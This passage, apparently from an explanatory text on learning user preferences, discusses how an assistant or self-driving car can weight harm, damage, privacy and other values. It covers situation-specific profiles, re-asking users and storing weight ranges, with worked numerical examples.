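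Suppose the weights in every situation are 0.8 for physical harm and 0.2 for damage to the car. On an ordinary drive, two manoeuvres might differ by 0.05 on harm and 0.5 on damage. Harm then contributes 0.04 to the difference between the totals and damage contributes 0.10, so damage seems more relevant. If a pedestrian's life is at stake and the manoeuvres differ by 1 on harm, harm contributes 0.80 and damage still contributes 0.10. The thesis extension worked in the same way.

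To test whether the weights themselves change, researchers would have to ask about the same amounts in both situations. For example, they could ask how much damage to the car a person would accept to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of injury, first on an ordinary drive and then in an emergency. If the answers matched, better action scores would be enough and the car would not need a second profile.

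### Remedies and what they cost

If the weights differ between situations, an assistant can keep a separate profile for each kind, such as health, money and family. Under the best conditions, it needs about 64 choices to distinguish a weight of 0.40 from one of 0.45, so four profiles would take about 256. The assistant also has to recognise which situation it is in. If a car has one profile for critical situations and another for ordinary ones, a tiny difference in its risk estimate could decide whether it swerves. A design that needs fewer choices starts every situation from the user's general profile and adjusts it only as choices from that situation accumulate.

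Asking people for their weights again deals with lasting change, but they tire of it. In the study by Keswani and colleagues, only 132 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks (11%) completed all five sessions, which took about 22 minutes each, even though they were paid. Unpaid users would probably give up sooner. An assistant could ask again only when a user's choices stop fitting the profile, but it needs an accurate profile to detect this. If a profile normally mispredicts 8% of choices, five errors in 20 would be a warning, because that many happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A profile that normally mispredicts 40% would need 13 errors in 20 to give equally strong evidence.

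An assistant can also store a range for each weight, as in the approach that López-García and colleagues build on, and act without asking the user only if one option wins throughout the range. Suppose that over three sessions the woman's weight for family closeness stays at 0.2, her privacy weight ranges from 0.31 to 0.36, and the rest goes to safety. The camera wins throughout that range, so her inconsistency does not affect the decision. If her privacy weight ranged from 0.34 to 0.42, the range would include the tie at 0.375 and the assistant would have to ask her.

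Ranges suit random variation and need no theory of its cause, but the kidney studies did not test them. Wide ranges make the assistant ask questions often, which defeats part of the purpose of having one. Ranges also handle a real change of mind badly. If the woman's privacy weight went from 0.2 to 0.6 after her neighbour's camera was hacked, a range covering both would still include her old weight, along with many she never held. After a change like this, the assistant should drop the old profile and ask her a few new trade-off questions.
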